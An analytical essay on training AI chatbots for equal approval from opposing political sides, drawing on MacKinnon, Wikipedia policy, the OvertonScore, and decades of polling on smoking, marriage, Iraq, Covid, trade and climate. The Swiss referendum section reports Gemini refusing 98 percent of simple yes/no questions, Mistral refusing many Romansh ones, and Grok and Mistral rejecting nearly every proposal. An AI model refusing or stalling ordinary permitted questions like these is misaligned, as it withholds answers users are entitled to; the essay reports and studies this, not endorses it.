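In *Weaponizing the First Amendment*, MacKinnon (2020) makes a criticism that doesn't depend on a default. She argues that over a century, American free speech law has gone from protecting the powerless to being a weapon for the powerful. She places much of the blame on the doctrine that government must be neutral about the content and viewpoint of speech. The cases she regards as turning points include *Collin v. Smith*, on anti-Semitic speech, and *American Booksellers v. Hudnut*, on pornography.

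She objects to treating groups as formally equal when one dominates the other. She writes in *Weaponizing the First Amendment* that, in practice, the doctrine has been "an instrument of reproduction of the status quo" because it cannot reliably distinguish dominance from subordination. Maximum equal approval is a kind of formal equality, as Stray and colleagues acknowledge. If employers and employees disagreed about a labour law, the formula would call for satisfying both equally, regardless of the power one has over the other.

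One of the three replies Stray and colleagues give is that equal approval protects minorities, which are often the less powerful side. This is right in many cases, but only where the smaller group is also the less powerful one. Under apartheid, white South Africans were a small minority and ruled the country. Requiring equal approval from black and white South Africans would have given the rulers influence over an answer far beyond their share of the population.

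They also argue that favouring one side, even the weaker one, would drive the other side away from the shared source of information and make every other dispute harder to resolve. This is a reason to tolerate the problem MacKinnon describes, but how strong a reason depends on how much a shared source achieves. In their survey, people who approved of an answer were more likely to say they trusted the model and would use it again. The survey didn't test whether this trust helps opponents settle disputes, or whether it helps the weaker side in particular.

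Finally, Stray and colleagues begin by treating the sides alike because people disagree about which side has more power. Groups in conflict often compete over which has suffered more, so a developer who wanted to correct for power would first have to take a side in that dispute. This seems to be their best reply for a company that serves a whole country, since a company's ranking of the powerful would itself be a political judgment, made by people with a good deal of power. It doesn't show that equal weight is correct, and they concede that it may not always be. They say it could be useful in some situations to count one side's approval for more. Their formula would allow this, but they leave when to do so to later work.

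### Swiss referendums

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether existing models favour the status quo on concrete choices. Swiss citizens vote on national proposals up to four times a year, and the government sends them a booklet explaining the proposals. Barmettler gave nine leading models text from the booklets for 48 votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, and told them to answer only yes or no. The main results use short German summaries without arguments for or against. Google's Gemini refused 98 percent of these questions, which left eight models.

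Barmettler also gave a larger group of models a Swiss election questionnaire with 75 policy questions, such as whether the country should have a national minimum wage. Their answers agreed most with parties on the left, as earlier research had found. On the questionnaire, the eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. On the referendums, most of the eight agreed more with Die Mitte and the centre-right FDP than with any other party.

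The models may have moved to the centre without becoming more conservative. Swiss left-wing parties recommend a yes more often than other parties do, so a model that rejects more proposals will match their recommendations less often, whether or not it supports their aims. Barmettler thinks this is a likely explanation, because the referendums described specific bills with costs attached, while the questionnaire was more abstract. The two tests also used different answer scales, which makes the size of the change uncertain but can't easily explain its direction.

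Two models rejected nearly everything. Grok answered no on 94 percent of the proposals and Mistral on 83 percent, while none of the other six differed significantly from an even split. Barmettler then separated the proposals for which a yes was the progressive choice from those for which it was the conservative one:

| Model | No, when yes was progressive | No, when yes was conservative |
|---|---|---|
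| Grok | 91% | 94% |
| Mistral | 78% | 88% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The two models also weren't simply predicting the results. GPT-5.4 answered yes on 48 percent of the proposals and matched the outcome in all but one vote, so about half of the proposals must have passed.

This is good evidence of aversion to change in two models, but only under some conditions. When Grok was given the full booklet, with arguments from both sides, its share of yes answers rose from 6 to 25 percent, although the rise reflects just seven changed answers. Mistral answered yes to 17 percent of the proposals in German and 82 percent in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. It refused many of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals as no would lower the Romansh figure to about 48 percent. A general preference for existing law should not depend so heavily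 on the language of the question.

The study also doesn't show that training for approval from both parties caused the aversion. Barmettler suggests that training models to be helpful and harmless may have made them cautious, but didn't test this and had no model trained for cross-partisan approval to compare with the others. To test the link, a researcher could train two copies of one model, one on approval from both sides and one on ordinary ratings, and give both the same 48 proposals.

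## Minority positions, and those later vindicated

Maximum equal approval gives no special protection to existing law, but it can still disadvantage a view because few people hold it. When Gallup first asked Americans in 1958 whether they approved of marriage between white and black people, 4 percent did. By 2021 the figure was 94 percent. If chatbots had existed in 1958, a developer who wanted approval from both parties could have excluded that 4 percent from the people whose approval it sought, or included them and still marked down every answer that took their view.

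The harm to a group depends on how the model would otherwise have treated its view. The model could have mentioned the view in one sentence, presented it fairly with arguments its holders would recognise as their own, or endorsed it. A group that counts as a side loses only the endorsement, as do its opponents, while a group that doesn't count also loses the fair presentation and perhaps even the mention.

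### Who gets counted

Stray and colleagues suggest a rule, which they have not yet tested, that guarantees a cohesive group a place in an answer if it has at least *n*/*k* members, where *n* is the population and *k* the number of sides in the answer. A view held by 4 percent would need an answer with 25 sides to be guaranteed a place. Stray guessed in 2025 that the practical limit might be as low as three to five groups, which would put the threshold between 20 and 33 percent. A smaller group might still get a place if the larger ones leave one free.

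The group must also be "cohesive", meaning that its members' opinions are close together by whatever measure of distance the researcher picks. If 30 percent of people reject the majority view for six unrelated reasons, they may get no place, even though together they pass the threshold.

Stray argues for representing people rather than ideas on moral grounds, because people who disagree deserve equal respect, and on practical grounds, because factions shut out of normal politics may turn against democracy. The practical argument is weaker for a scattered 4 percent than for a quarter of the country. The moral argument applies to one person as much as to a million, so it can't justify a cut-off by size, which comes instead from the reader's limited time.

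Stray would make exceptions to the rule. Someone who asks about the shape of the Earth should normally just hear that it is round. But if the person asking believes in a flat Earth, Stray thinks the answer should include the best arguments for that belief, in the hope that the person finds the arguments against it more convincing. This would help a 4 percent minority only in conversations with its own members. The other 96 percent of users, whom the minority would need to persuade, would still not hear its case.

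Stray also remarks that a question without debate isn't controversial and has a reasonable consensus answer. That holds for the shape of the Earth, but not for interracial marriage in 1958, when the consensus was that it was wrong.

Even a researcher who wanted to take a 4 percent minority's approval into account would struggle to measure it. In the PARETO survey, only about 19 people rated each answer, so on average fewer than one of them would belong to such a minority. The researcher would have to recruit its members specifically, and would have to know in advance which minorities to look for.

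### Wikipedia and the OvertonScore

Wikipedia's editors have faced the same problem for more than two decades. Their policy gives a view space according to its prominence in reliable sources, mainly scholarship and established news organisations, regardless of how many members of the public believe it. Jimmy Wales, who co-founded the site, wrote in 2003 that a view held by an extremely small minority does not belong on Wikipedia, whether or not it is true, except perhaps in a side article.

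Sanger, the other founder, objects to how editors now apply this. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he argues that well-informed people disagree about which views are significant and which sources are reliable, so a policy based on those judgments favors one side before anyone writes an article. He accepts that an encyclopedia can't include every crank, but complains that editors choose which views to favor without regard to what the general population believes. That is close to an argument for counting people, as Stray and colleagues do. Counting people, however, would exclude a finding that most scientists accept but most voters have never heard of.

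The OvertonScore gives small groups more weight. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people chosen to resemble the American population. Each person wrote a short opinion on three of 60 questions, voted on other people's opinions, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their own. An algorithm then grouped participants who had voted alike. An answer covers a group's viewpoint if the group rates it at least 4 out of 5 on average, and the score is the fraction of viewpoints covered.

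The algorithm found six viewpoints on gun control. About 61 percent of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5 percent wanted some regulation while affirming the right to own guns. An answer covering only these two viewpoints would score 2/6, or 0.33, with both counting equally. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. The same answer would then score 0.66, with only 0.05 coming from the smaller group's viewpoint.

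The models did poorly on both versions, averaging 0.39 unweighted and 0.48 weighted. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint on every question would have scored 0.169 on the unweighted version, which implies that each question usually had about six viewpoints and the models covered two or three of them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues got only 0.69 even after pooling the best answers from all eight models. So small groups often go unrepresented, and a cross-partisan target can't be the cause in these models, because there is no sign that anyone trained them on one.

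The evidence that political neutrality itself leads models to omit minority positions is weaker. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with slant ratings collected by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and found that models with less perceived slant tended to cover fewer viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini, which raters in the other study had judged the second most slanted model, covered the most viewpoints on the shared questions. But the correlation, −0.41 across only seven models, could easily have arisen by chance.

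The score also rests on very few people. With about 60 participants per question, a viewpoint held by 5 percent of them is held by about three people. The definition of the Overton window that Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt includes views that have suggestive evidence behind them, even if few people hold them. But their method can find only views that participants voted for, so it would miss a hypothesis known to specialists but absent from the panel.

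| Rule | What earns a place | A view held by 4 percent of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues, four sides | Support from a quarter of the population | No guaranteed place |
| OvertonScore, unweighted | Forming a distinct group in the panel | Counts as much as the majority, if the panel contains it |
| OvertonScore, weighted | Forming a distinct group in the panel | Counts for 0.04 |
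| Wikipedia | Prominence in reliable sources | Depends on scholars and journalists |

Stray and colleagues have a fair criticism of the unweighted score. It never falls when an answer adds another viewpoint, even if readers stop reading or dislike the addition. Training a model on it would produce very long answers.

### Counted, but approved by one side

Even when a view counts as one of the two sides, a model trained for approval from both is unlikely to endorse it while the other side objects. In the PARETO ratings, one-sided answers averaged about 0.75 from people who agreed with them and 0.48 from people who didn't, while the balanced answer averaged at least 0.68 from each side. One participant thought Claude's answer on birthright citizenship seemed biased because it called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". The approval score would have been the same whether or not that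 phrase was accurate.

These averages give a rough idea of when an endorsement could win. If the two sides are parties and a share *p* of one party agrees with a view, an answer endorsing it would average 0.75*p* + 0.48(1 − *p*) in that party. That exceeds the balanced answer's 0.68 only if *p* is above 0.74. If the developer rewards the lower of the two parties' scores, the endorsement beats the balanced answer only once about three-quarters of the more sceptical party agree.

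If the sides are positions on the issue, as in PARETO, opponents of a view disagree with an endorsement of it by definition. The endorsement can win only when they are too few to count as a side, which with four sides means less than a quarter of the population. Either way, a view must grow from a minority to roughly a three-quarters majority before the target favours saying that it is right.

Losing a model's endorsement matters less for a minority position if the model will still argue for it when asked. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write short essays on 62 political statements while playing people with extreme views, then mapped the positions each model would argue for. GPT-4o's default views were near the economic centre, but it would argue for positions covering 57 percent of the map. DeepSeek's R1, also near the centre by default, covered about 1 percent.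 Most models would not argue for authoritarian views, or for views that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal. These are older models, but the gap between GPT-4o and R1 shows that models with moderate default answers can differ greatly in how they treat minority views on request.

### Smoking and lung cancer

Smoking is the best case for applying the test to the past, because the truth is known and pollsters asked nearly the same question for decades. The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939. Later studies compared cancer patients with other people and tracked smokers and non-smokers over time. According to the review *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*, scientists considered the link proven by 1954.

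The American public did not. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects the polls. The table gives the results when Gallup asked whether smoking is one of the causes of lung cancer. The last column splits people without a clear answer evenly between yes and no.

| Poll | Yes | No | Other or no opinion | Yes, after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
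| January 1954 | 39% | 29% | 32% | 55% |
| May 1960 | 50% | 28% | 21% | 61% |
| March 1964 | 62% | 17% | 21% | 73% |
| July 1969 | 67% | 12% | 21% | 78% |
| August 1977 | 81% | 11% | 9% | 86% |
| July 1990 | 94% | 3% | 2% | 95% |

Gallup's own retrospective, *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby* (Blizzard), gives slightly different figures, such as 41 percent for 1954 and 64 percent for 1969, but shows the same trend.

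In the 1950s, people had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer but didn't believe it. In two polls in 1954, 82 and 90 percent of Americans said they had recently heard or read the claim. Duch and colleagues write that 77 percent knew of the American Cancer Society's report in 1957, a figure George Gallup called phenomenal. A chatbot that only mentioned the claim would have told most users nothing new.

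The following estimate of what training for approval from both sides would have rewarded is an inference, and it uses approval levels from a 2026 survey about questions of value. In 1954, 39 percent supported the correct view that smoking causes lung cancer, so both that view and its denial would have counted as sides and been presented fairly. The answer with the highest approval from both sides would probably have said that the matter was under debate. If the sides were parties, and both were close to the national average, an answer stating that smoking causes lung cancer would have started to get the most approval between 1964 and 1969. If the sides were positions, this could have happened a little earlier, since the share answering no stayed below a quarter from 1962 on. The delay would have been roughly eight to fifteen years after scientists had settled the question.

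The delay could have been longer if a developer had treated smokers and non-smokers as the two sides, which might have been reasonable because between 40 and 45 percent of Americans smoked throughout this period. It could also have been shorter, because people who accept a fact may dislike an answer that treats it as open. Their disapproval would lower the score that an answer endorsing the fact had to beat.

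An approval target would also have been open to manipulation. In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies and a public relations executive, John Hill, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes the plan as funding research and amplifying sceptics to make the question of whether smoking was harmful look unsettled. Keeping about a quarter of people in doubt would have been enough for "experts disagree" to remain the best-scoring answer.

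### Interracial and same-sex marriage

The two marriage cases are about values, and the target would probably have treated them differently. Approval of interracial marriage was 4 percent in 1958 and only 20 percent in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court struck down the bans remaining in sixteen states. With four sides, supporters of interracial marriage would not have had a guaranteed place until about 1972, when 29 percent approved. Before that, a model trained for approval from both parties would probably have reported that the great majority of Americans disapproved, and might not have given the supporters' arguments at all.

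Dividing the panel by race instead of party would have changed this. In Gallup's 1968 poll, 56 percent of black Americans approved of interracial marriage, compared with 17 percent of white Americans, so a developer would have found majority support in one group. Dividing the panel by party would mostly have hidden that support, because both parties were mostly white and had many white voters who disapproved. Party was therefore a poor way to choose the sides on this question.

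Supporters of same-sex marriage passed the threshold much earlier in their campaign. Roughly one American in ten supported it in 1988, too few to qualify, but by 1996 Gallup found 27 percent in favour, including 33 percent of Democrats and 16 percent of Republicans. Supporters would then narrowly have qualified as one of four sides, and their arguments would have appeared in every balanced answer for the nineteen years before the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. This would have helped them considerably if those arguments were good.

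An answer endorsing same-sex marriage, though, would probably never have won. Republican support peaked at 55 percent in 2021 and 2022, well short of three-quarters, and fell to 41 percent by 2025. About three in ten Americans were still opposed, enough to count as a side. A critic will say that the target still treats the question as open after the country has settled it. A defender can reply that the question isn't settled when 41 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats support same-sex marriage, and that it isn't a chatbot's job to tell users the answer.

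### Iraqi weapons and the origin of Covid-19

Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, polls found that roughly eight or nine in ten Americans, depending on the wording, believed that Iraq had, or probably had, weapons of mass destruction. Majorities of both parties agreed. The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government set up to search for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active programme to replace it.

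In this case, training for approval from both parties would probably have rewarded a confident falsehood. There was no large group of doubters to represent, so saying that Iraq had the weapons would have pleased both sides more than a balanced answer. But it is hard to name a standard available at the time that would have done much better. American intelligence agencies also said that Iraq had the weapons, although the State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear programme. The most useful fact was that United Nations inspectors in Iraq had not found any stockpiles. An answer could have included this without losing much approval, so a developer who also required factual completeness would have had a better answer.

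The evidence did not end the disagreement. In a national Fairleigh Dickinson University poll at the turn of 2015, about four in ten Americans, including half of Republicans, said it was definitely or probably true that American forces had found an active weapons programme in Iraq. A model that correctly said they had not could still have lost approval from one side more than ten years after the search ended.

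The origin of Covid-19 is still unsettled, so nobody can say whether the minority was right. In March 2020, the Pew Research Center found that 29 percent of Americans thought the virus had been made in a laboratory. That would have been enough for one of four places, but the 29 percent were divided. Most believed it had been made on purpose, and only 6 percent of Americans thought it had been made by accident. Scientists later took the accident theory more seriously, but it would have had no guaranteed place of its own.

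Even so, a cross-partisan target would probably have been more open to the laboratory hypothesis than the institutions that relied on expert judgment. Facebook announced in February 2021 that it would remove claims that the virus was man-made, and reversed this policy in May. Sanger reports that Wikipedia's editors at first kept the hypothesis out of articles or called it a conspiracy theory. He says that as of June 2025, the article on the virus's origin still described such explanations as unsupported by evidence. Sanger also says that many mainstream scientists think a leak most likely. This is doubtful, because the 168 experts the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed for a 2024 report gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 percent.

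According to the polling company YouGov, by March 2023 about two-thirds of Americans thought it was definitely or probably true that the virus came from a laboratory, including about half of Democrats and more than eight in ten Republicans. The answer that scored best with both parties would probably have presented both the laboratory and natural-origin hypotheses. If the experts were right, that answer would have overstated the case for a laboratory, but it would have been closer to their view than banning the subject or stating confidently that the virus had leaked.

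### How often minorities turn out to be right

Unpopular views that were later accepted are much easier to list than those that stayed unpopular because they were wrong, since most people have forgotten the wrong ones. Cases like smoking show that training for approval from both parties can penalize a correct view, but they don't show how often this would happen. A developer who favoured every minority position to avoid penalizing a correct one would mostly be promoting errors.

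Minority positions turn out to be right less often than accepted views, partly because a question can have many minority positions but usually has only one accepted view. If ten minority explanations of the same event contradict one another, at most one can be right, so no more than a tenth of them can be vindicated.

Medicine comes closest to providing a base rate, because researchers test established practices in trials. The physician Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested a practice already in use. In 146 of them, or 40 percent, the practice proved no better than what it had replaced or than doing less. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

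That failure rate is surprisingly high for accepted medical opinion, but it doesn't measure how often minorities are right. Researchers are more likely to test a practice when they already doubt it, so the share of all practices that would fail is probably lower. Showing that a treatment doesn't work also doesn't vindicate everyone who rejected it, because some of them will have preferred something worse. And the doubters were often doctors with good evidence, who are not much like a random 4 percent of voters. There is no comparable count for political and moral views, because there is no agreed list of past minority positions.

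A developer can still work out how high the rate would have to be. Let *B* be the benefit of favouring a minority position that is later vindicated, *C* the cost of favouring one that isn't, and *p* the share that are vindicated. The average gain is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and this is positive only if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the benefit of favouring a right position equals the cost of favouring a wrong one, more than half of the favoured positions have to be right for the total benefit to exceed the total cost. That threshold falls to one in ten if the benefit is nine times the cost, and rises to nine in ten if the cost is nine times the benefit.

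The answer therefore depends on whether "favouring" a minority view means mentioning it, presenting it at length or endorsing it. A mention takes a few seconds to read, and the benefit could be large if the view is right and the reader looks into it, so even a low success rate would justify one. Presenting the view at length is harder to justify, because an answer has room for only a few positions and a weakly supported view may displace a better one. Endorsing it is the hardest to justify. A chatbot that endorsed a false cure for cancer could kill people, and no plausible base rate of minority views proving right would justify that.

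A developer also does not have to treat all minority views alike. In 1954, several large studies supported the view that smoking causes lung cancer, so it was far more likely to be right than the average unpopular belief. The objection that most minority views are wrong is therefore a reason not to favor minority views in general, but not a reason to avoid favoring those with good evidence. A panel's approval is a poor way to identify well-supported views, since most of the Americans who doubted the link in 1954 had heard about the research.

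### Mill's argument, and who decides what was vindicated

The classic defence of unpopular opinions is the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be wrong. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to correct an error. If it is partly true, they lose the part that is true. If it is false, they lose a challenge to their own belief, and people who never hear a belief challenged forget the reasons for it and hold it as a prejudice. Mill adds that ages are as fallible as individuals, since every age has held opinions that later ones found absurd.

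Stray and colleagues cite Mill in support of balanced answers, and he did want people to hear opposing arguments in their strongest form from those who believe them. But his reasons don't fit the *n*/*k* rule, which gives a view less protection as its support shrinks. Mill thought an opinion held by one person could be true or contain a missing part of the truth. He also said that when two opinions compete, the one in the minority at that time and place has the better claim to encouragement, because it is likely to represent interests that the majority is neglecting.

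Mill's argument only partly supports the critic. He was writing about silencing people by law or social pressure, and a chatbot that leaves a view out of one answer has not silenced anyone who holds it. A chatbot may also have only 300 words to cover the debate, a constraint Mill did not face. His argument is stronger when one company's model answers the same question for millions of people, because most of them may never hear a view that its answers leave out.

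Mill's argument also supports hearing minority opinions, not believing them. He thought people were entitled to act on an opinion once they had heard the objections to it and could answer them. So a model that presented a minority view fairly would satisfy him, even if it never endorsed the view.

The critic has a further difficulty on moral questions. On the definition used here, saying that supporters of interracial marriage were vindicated means that most people now agree with them on reflection. This judges them by present opinion, the standard the critic wants to reject. The verdict can also depend heavily on when the test is run. Campaigners against alcohol were a minority for decades before they won a constitutional ban in 1919, and someone running this test in 1920 might have counted them as vindicated, but the United States repealed the ban in 1933.

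One answer is that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, so the 4 percent were right in 1958 and would have been right even if opinion had never changed. Many philosophers believe this, but it gives a developer no way to tell which of today's minority views are right. A more modest answer is to look at why opinion changed. If people changed their minds after hearing arguments, learning facts or getting to know those affected, the new opinion deserves more respect than one that spread because disagreeing became risky. This test is hard to apply, but it doesn't depend on how many people hold the view now.

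Most Americans today believe that most Americans in 1958 were wrong about interracial marriage. Anyone who believes this has to accept that a large majority can be confidently and badly wrong about a moral question, and there is no obvious reason why a panel surveyed in 2026 should be an exception. But this argument slightly and equally supports every unpopular moral view, including the ones that deserve to stay unpopular. It is a good reason to let a model mention and explain such views, but not to have it endorse any of them.

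## How party change moves the midpoint

How a panel judges any view depends partly on where the two main sides stand, and both change their positions. A simple model shows how those changes affect an answer.

Put the possible answers on a line, and let *L* and *R* be the positions that the left and the right like best. Suppose each side's approval starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 for every squared unit between the answer and its favourite position. For an answer at *x*:

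left's approval = 1 − 0.1(*x* − *L*)²

right's approval = 1 − 0.1(*x* − *R*)²

The two sides' approval is equal when *x* is at the midpoint between *L* and *R*, which is (*L* + *R*)/2. If the left is at −1 and the right at +1, the midpoint is 0, where each side's approval is 0.90.

Suppose the right moves to +2 while the left stays where it was. The old answer at 0 still gets 0.90 from the left but only 0.60 from the right. A developer who retrains on the new ratings will move the answer to 0.5, where both sides give it 0.775. The answer changes because the right moved, without any new evidence on the question.

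| What happens | *L* | *R* | Midpoint | Approval from each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| The right moves away | −1 | +2 | 0.5 | 0.775 |
| Both move apart | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Both move right | 0 | +2 | 1 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the answer has moved by a full unit, but the approval score is the same as at the start. Developers who watch only the score would miss the shift.

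A balanced answer need not state a midpoint, so it can change in a way that this simple model doesn't capture. Suppose opponents of a carbon tax switched from arguing mainly about its cost to arguing that the climate isn't warming. The answer would still give each side a paragraph and reach no conclusion, but one paragraph would now contain a false claim. Researchers who compared only the conclusions of old and new answers would miss this.

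### What can move a side

A party's position is an average over its voters, so it can change without anyone changing their mind. Take a left party with voters at −2, −1 and 0, and a right party with voters at 0, 1 and 2. The midpoint between the parties is 0. If the left's voter at 0 joins the right, the left's average falls from −1 to −1.5 because it has lost its most moderate voter. The right's average falls from 1 to 0.75 because it has gained a moderate. The midpoint moves left to −0.375, even though the right party grew. Party membership does shift in practice. According to Gallup's *Congress and the Public*, Republicans had the advantage in party identification in 2024, and Democrats had it by the second quarter of 2025.

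Generational replacement is slower. Older voters die, younger ones reach voting age, and the average changes if the two groups disagree. EPIC (2025), an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, found that belief in human-driven climate change rose from 26 to 42 percent among Republicans under 45 between 2017 and 2025, but only from 26 to 29 percent among older ones. New voters alone can't explain the rise among younger Republicans. Roughly 30 percent of an under-45 age group is replaced in eight years, so if everyone else had kept their 2017 views, about 80 percent of the newcomers would have had to accept human-driven climate change. The actual share is about four in ten among Republicans under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). Many younger Republicans must therefore have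 changed their minds, or people with different views must have joined or left the party.

Voters may change their minds because they heard a good argument or because they followed a leader, and an ordinary poll can't show which. For *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people. He found that voters often adopted the policies of a politician they already supported, and seldom switched to a politician because of his policies. In 2017 Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Donald Trump backed a liberal policy and told others that he backed the conservative alternative. Many moved toward whichever position they were told he held. Following a leader can be sensible for someone with little time to study a question, but the resulting change in opinion carries information only if the leader had a good reason to move.

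Finally, the panel or the question can change while opinion stays the same. In May 2015, Pew Research Center (2015) found that 53 percent of Republicans thought free trade agreements had been good for the country. Including people who only lean Republican raised the figure to 56 percent. Question wording can matter much more. In March 2026, 90 percent of Democrats told Gallup that human activity was the main cause of warming, but only 75 percent told Pew the same. Gallup asked people to choose between human pollution and natural changes, while Pew's respondents could also say that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they weren't sure. A developer who switched from one question to the other between training rounds could mistake that 15-point gap for a change in public opinion.

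### Realignment and the record of Congress

Some shifts in the midpoint last for generations. V. O. Key's *A Theory of Critical Elections* (1955) described elections in which large groups of voters change their loyalties sharply and don't go back. He later described a slower change, in which a group drifts from one party to the other over decades. Edward Carmines and James Stimson explained in *Issue Evolution* (1989) how a single issue can cause lasting party change, using race as their main case. When the House first passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, 80 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats voted for it. That year the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater for president, though he had voted against the act in the Senate. In Carmines and Stimson's account, politicians and activists changed sides first, voters gradually noticed, and the two parties' supporters then moved apart.

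Eric Schickler's *Racial Realignment* (2016) disputes that order, arguing that Democratic voters and activists in the North were pushing their party toward civil rights from the late 1930s, long before its national leaders moved. If Carmines and Stimson are right, a model trained for approval from both parties would mostly have followed politicians, after a delay, whereas on Schickler's account it would have picked up a change that began among ordinary people. Either way, approval from Republicans on a question about race would have meant something different in 1980 than in 1960.

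Political scientists usually measure party movement in Congress with DW-NOMINATE, which estimates each member's position from their votes. It assumes that each member has a preferred position and tends to vote for whichever outcome is closer to it, with some random error. The method then finds the positions that make the recorded votes most likely. Members who serve for many years link the scores of one Congress to the next, because they voted alongside both earlier and later colleagues. According to Voteview's *About the project*, the main dimension through most of American history has run from liberal to conservative. A second dimension captures splits within the parties, including those over slavery, currency and civil rights.

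Pew's 2022 analysis of these scores put the average House Democrat at −0.31 in the early 1970s and −0.38 fifty years later, while the average Republican went from 0.25 to 0.51. The midpoint therefore moved right, from −0.03 to 0.065, and the gap between the parties grew from 0.56 to 0.89. In the model, these changes would make the answer slightly more conservative and lower its approval score.

These numbers are hard to compare reliably across eras. *Substance and Change in Congressional Ideology* notes that the dimensions don't always keep the same ideological meaning. In the 1920s, for example, party lines matched the main ideological debates poorly. The paper also finds the method badly suited to rapid change. One version of the scores on Voteview uses 650 people who served in both chambers to put the House and Senate on one scale, but it gives each member the same position for a whole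 career, so it can't show changes in a member's views.

Congress also votes on different bills in different decades, so a member who scored 0.3 in 1960 and one who scores 0.3 today can hold quite different views on health insurance, for example. The Bulwark's *The Mismeasure of Ideology* adds that pressure from party leaders and control of the agenda affect votes. The scores are therefore decent evidence that the parties in Congress have separated, but weak evidence of where the middle of public opinion lies.

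### Trade and Russia

Polls broken down by party are closer to what a panel would measure. The table shows the share of each party that told Pew free trade agreements had been good for the United States.

| Survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | 40% | 28% |
| May 2015 | 58% | 53% |
| October 2016 | 59% | 29% |
| 2017 | 67% | 36% |
| A few years later | 73% | 59% |

The first row comes from Pew Research Center's *Free Trade Agreements Are Expensive* (2010). Its question mentioned the North American Free Trade Agreement and the World Trade Organization, which may have lowered support. The 2016 and 2017 figures come from Pew's *Support for free trade agreements rebounds modestly, but wide partisan differences remain*. The last row comes from a Pew text reposted by WITA, a trade association in Washington. The last three rows include people who lean toward a party.

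Trump made opposition to trade agreements a signature issue of his 2016 campaign. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, support for these agreements fell from 56 to 29 percent in about 17 months. People changing party can't explain a fall that large. If nobody had changed their mind, nearly four in ten Republicans, all supporters of the agreements, would have had to leave the party, or the party would have had to almost double in size by attracting only people who didn't support them. New evidence isn't a good explanation either. Economists had recently found that imports from China eliminated more American jobs than they had expected, but Democrats could read the same research and became more favourable to trade.

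Republican support for trade then recovered. By February 2026, 74 percent of Republicans and 89 percent of Democrats saw foreign trade as an opportunity for growth, according to Gallup's *Top U.S. Foreign Policy Priority* (2026). Gallup links the swings among Republicans to their confidence in whichever president is negotiating the deals. A model retrained every year on approval from both parties might have given answers more critical of trade agreements in 2016 and more favourable ones soon afterwards. The Republican shift against trade wasn't a realignment in Key's sense, because it didn't last.

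Opinion on Russia has moved just as much, though partly for better reasons. Gallup's *Republicans More Positive on U.S. Relations With Russia* (2018) reports that between 2014 and 2018, the share of Republicans calling Russia an ally or friendly rose from 22 to 40 percent, while the share of Democrats fell from 28 to 25 percent. Trump was seeking better relations with Russia at the time.

The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then gave people a plain reason to think worse of Russia. The share of Republicans calling Russia an enemy rose from 39 percent in January 2022 to 69 percent early in the war, according to Pew Research Center's *Republican Opinion Shifts on Russia-Ukraine War* (2025). It fell to 58 percent by 2024 and 40 percent by March 2025, even though the war was still going on (Pew Research Center, 2025). Pew Research Center's *Americans Have Become Less Confident in Trump's Decision-Making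 on Ukraine* (2026) reports 47 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats calling Russia an enemy in January 2026. The gap between the parties has narrowed from 22 points to 10.

Approval scores in the PARETO data suggested that an answer taking a position scores higher than a balanced one when about three-quarters of the more sceptical party agree with it. By that rough standard, an answer calling Russia an enemy nearly qualified in the spring of 2022 but fell far short three years later. A model that followed opinion as agreement rose would have been responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It is much harder to say what it would have been responding to as agreement fell, though some people may have decided that calling Russia an enemy made peace less likely.

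### Climate change and childhood vaccines

The table compares opinion on the cause of global warming with the scientific evidence. It shows the share of each party that told Gallup human activity is the main cause. The last column gives the most recent judgment on human influence that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, had made by the time of each poll.

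| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Average of the two | IPCC on human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 72% | 52% | 62% | "likely" the main cause |
| 2013 | 78% | 39% | 58.5% | "very likely" |
| 2018 | 89% | 35% | 62% | "extremely likely" |
| 2026 | 90% | 28% | 59% | "unequivocal" |

The first and last polls are from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, the second is from Gallup's 2013 report, and the third is from Brenan and Saad (2018), in *Poll*. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* explains that "extremely likely" meant scientists were at least 95 percent sure, and that governments approved the word "unequivocal" for the 2021 report. "Unequivocal" refers to the claim that humans have warmed the planet, which isn't quite the same as the claim that they are the main cause.

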